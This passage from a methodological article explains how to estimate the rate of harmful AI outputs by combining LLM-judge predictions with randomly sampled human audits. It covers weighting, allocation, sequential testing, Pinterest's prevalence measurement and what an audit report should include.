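$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac1N\sum_{i\in s}\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{\pi_i}$$

An output with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 outputs if it is selected, so every output counts once on average. Every output must have some chance of selection, even those that look perfectly safe.

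The most efficient design grades more outputs where the errors vary most, a rule that Neyman published in 1934. Here it would make little difference if the evaluator had only the verdict. But suppose the judge also marks 9,700 of the unflagged outputs as borderline, and 3,400 of the 3,880 harmful unflagged outputs are among them. For an audit of 400, Neyman's rule would then select about 47 flagged outputs, 147 borderline ones and 206 of the rest. These are the approximate numbers of grades needed for a given 95% margin of error:

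| Audit design | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances, human grades only | 460 | 1,850 |
| Equal chances, corrected transferred grades | 430 | 1,710 |
| Equal chances, good predictions for all three groups | 330 | 1,310 |
| Neyman's rule, good predictions for all three groups | 150 | 610 |

The last row assumes that the evaluator already knows roughly how common harm is in each group. A small pilot audit can supply this.

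Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a general formula for the size of an audit. If human grades of *n*\* randomly chosen outputs would be enough without a judge, an evaluator with a judge still needs at least *n*\*(1 − ρ²), where ρ² is the share of the variation in human grades that the judge explains. For example, with ρ² = 0.7, an evaluator could replace 200 human grades with 65 by having the judge rate 2,000 outputs. Even if the judge rated millions, people would still need to grade about 60.

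Kim found that unequal sampling saved at most 12.9% in the designs tested, less than the table shows. Those designs assumed that human grades varied equally within each group and that the groups differed only in how predictable the grades were. When harm is rare, nearly all the outputs in some groups are harmless, so the evaluator can save many more grades there.

### Keeping the audit valid

The guarantee depends on people grading every output the random draw selects. If graders skip 20 of 400 outputs because they are too disturbing or too technical, the failure rate in the sample could be up to 5 points higher than the rate among the graded outputs. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* tested a similar problem by making expensive houses more likely to have a recorded price. Every method gave biased results, including an ordinary analysis of the recorded prices. If a grader can't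 assess an output, the evaluator should assign it to another grader rather than replace it with a different output.

The predictions must also be independent of the audit grades, so an evaluator who retrains the imputation model on the audited outputs needs cross-fitting. One of the paper's tests used the same labels for training and correction, with 1,000 external and 1,000 internal labels. For three of the four quantities, the resulting 90% intervals contained the truth only about half the time.

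Comparisons between groups need a separate correction for each group. Suppose an old model and its successor both have a transferred rate of 3.1%, but their true rates are 3.1% and 5.1%. If the evaluator audits equal numbers of outputs from both and applies the average correction to each, both estimates will be about 4.1%, hiding the difference between the models. Mozer shows that a larger audit doesn't reduce this bias.

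Some evaluators use an audit only to test the transfer. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends grading a small sample for each model or period and checking whether the average prediction error is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator should recalibrate the predictions or decline to give an estimate. The paper also suggests checking the errors separately for low and high scores, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

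Passing such a test may mean little. In the 5.1% case, an audit of 400 grades would miss the problem more than half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 930. The corrected estimate doesn't depend on detecting the problem, so the evaluator should report it even if the correction isn't statistically significant.

### Looking at the results more than once

A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value only if the evaluator checks the audit once. That error rate no longer holds if the evaluator checks after every batch and stops as soon as the interval is clearly above or below the limit. With checks after each of five equal batches, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 14%.

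The simple solutions are to fix the size of the audit in advance, or to plan a few looks at the results and use wider intervals. With five looks and 99% intervals, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value stays below 5%, but each interval needs about 73% more grades to be as narrow as a 95% interval.

Statisticians have also developed confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator checks the results. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine them with unequal sampling in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. As outputs arrive, their method estimates which kinds of output have human grades that are hardest to predict and sends more of those to people, while giving every output at least a minimum chance of being graded by a person.

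On data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. An ordinary interval of that width takes at most about 385 random labels if the sample size is fixed in advance, so being able to stop at any time more than doubles the number of labels needed. The extra labels are probably worth collecting when an evaluator monitors a model continuously, but less so for a single decision about release.

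### Measuring prevalence on a live platform

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates the share of views that went to content violating a given policy. Pinterest has used unequal random sampling for this every day for over a year. Counting views instead of items gives more weight to content that was seen more often. An evaluator of a chatbot could similarly weight each answer by how many users received it.

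Each item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model. The score affects only this chance, and the estimate divides each sampled item's contribution by it. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling the same number of items by views alone.

Relying too heavily on the risk score can widen the confidence interval. In a simulation, using the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few violations with low scores then had very large weights. When the researchers made the score less accurate, the intervals widened by up to 63%, but the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value. A bad risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, unlike a bad judge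 in a transfer.

In Pinterest's system, a language model labels the daily sample of 10,000 to 100,000 items, and people check a random subsample of the labels. When a harm is rare, the main danger is false alarms from the model, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce the bias they cause.

The company normally publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction only when the estimated false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, so false alarms could account for up to about a tenth of an uncorrected figure. When a weekly change triggers an alert, the team relabels the same items and sends the most influential violations to experts before accepting the change as real.

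### What to report

A report that gives a transferred failure rate should show where the grades came from: which model produced the graded outputs, who graded them and by what instructions, how the outputs reached the graders, and how many different prompts they came from. It should also give the versions of the judge and its prompt. Pinterest stores such a record for every daily run, along with the sampled items and their weights, so staff can trace any published number.

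The report should name the shared variables, explain why transportability is plausible for them, and say what share of the pool had too few donors. If the evaluator corrected a judge's verdicts with error rates measured on another model, Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index for the judge on each model, with confidence intervals. For any relation between harm and a variable recorded only in the pool, the report should give the range of possible values alongside the estimate that assumes conditional independence.

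*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* recommends publishing a reference estimate from the human labels alone beside the combined estimate. It also warns that a narrower interval doesn't prove the predictions are accurate. Arawjo warns against citing high agreement between a judge and people to justify testing the judge's raw scores for significance. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

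For the audit in the example, a short statement could read:

About 5.1% of the pool's 100,000 outputs are harmful (95% interval 3.1% to 7.2%). This estimate combines grades of 1,000 outputs from the previous model with an audit of 400 outputs drawn uniformly at random from the pool. Graders gave a verdict on all 400. The audit grades alone give an estimate of 5.5%. The earlier grades alone give 3.1%, which is too low for this model, so they should not be used without the audit. The transferred grades are averages for outputs with the same verdict, so they do not show whether any particular output is harmful.
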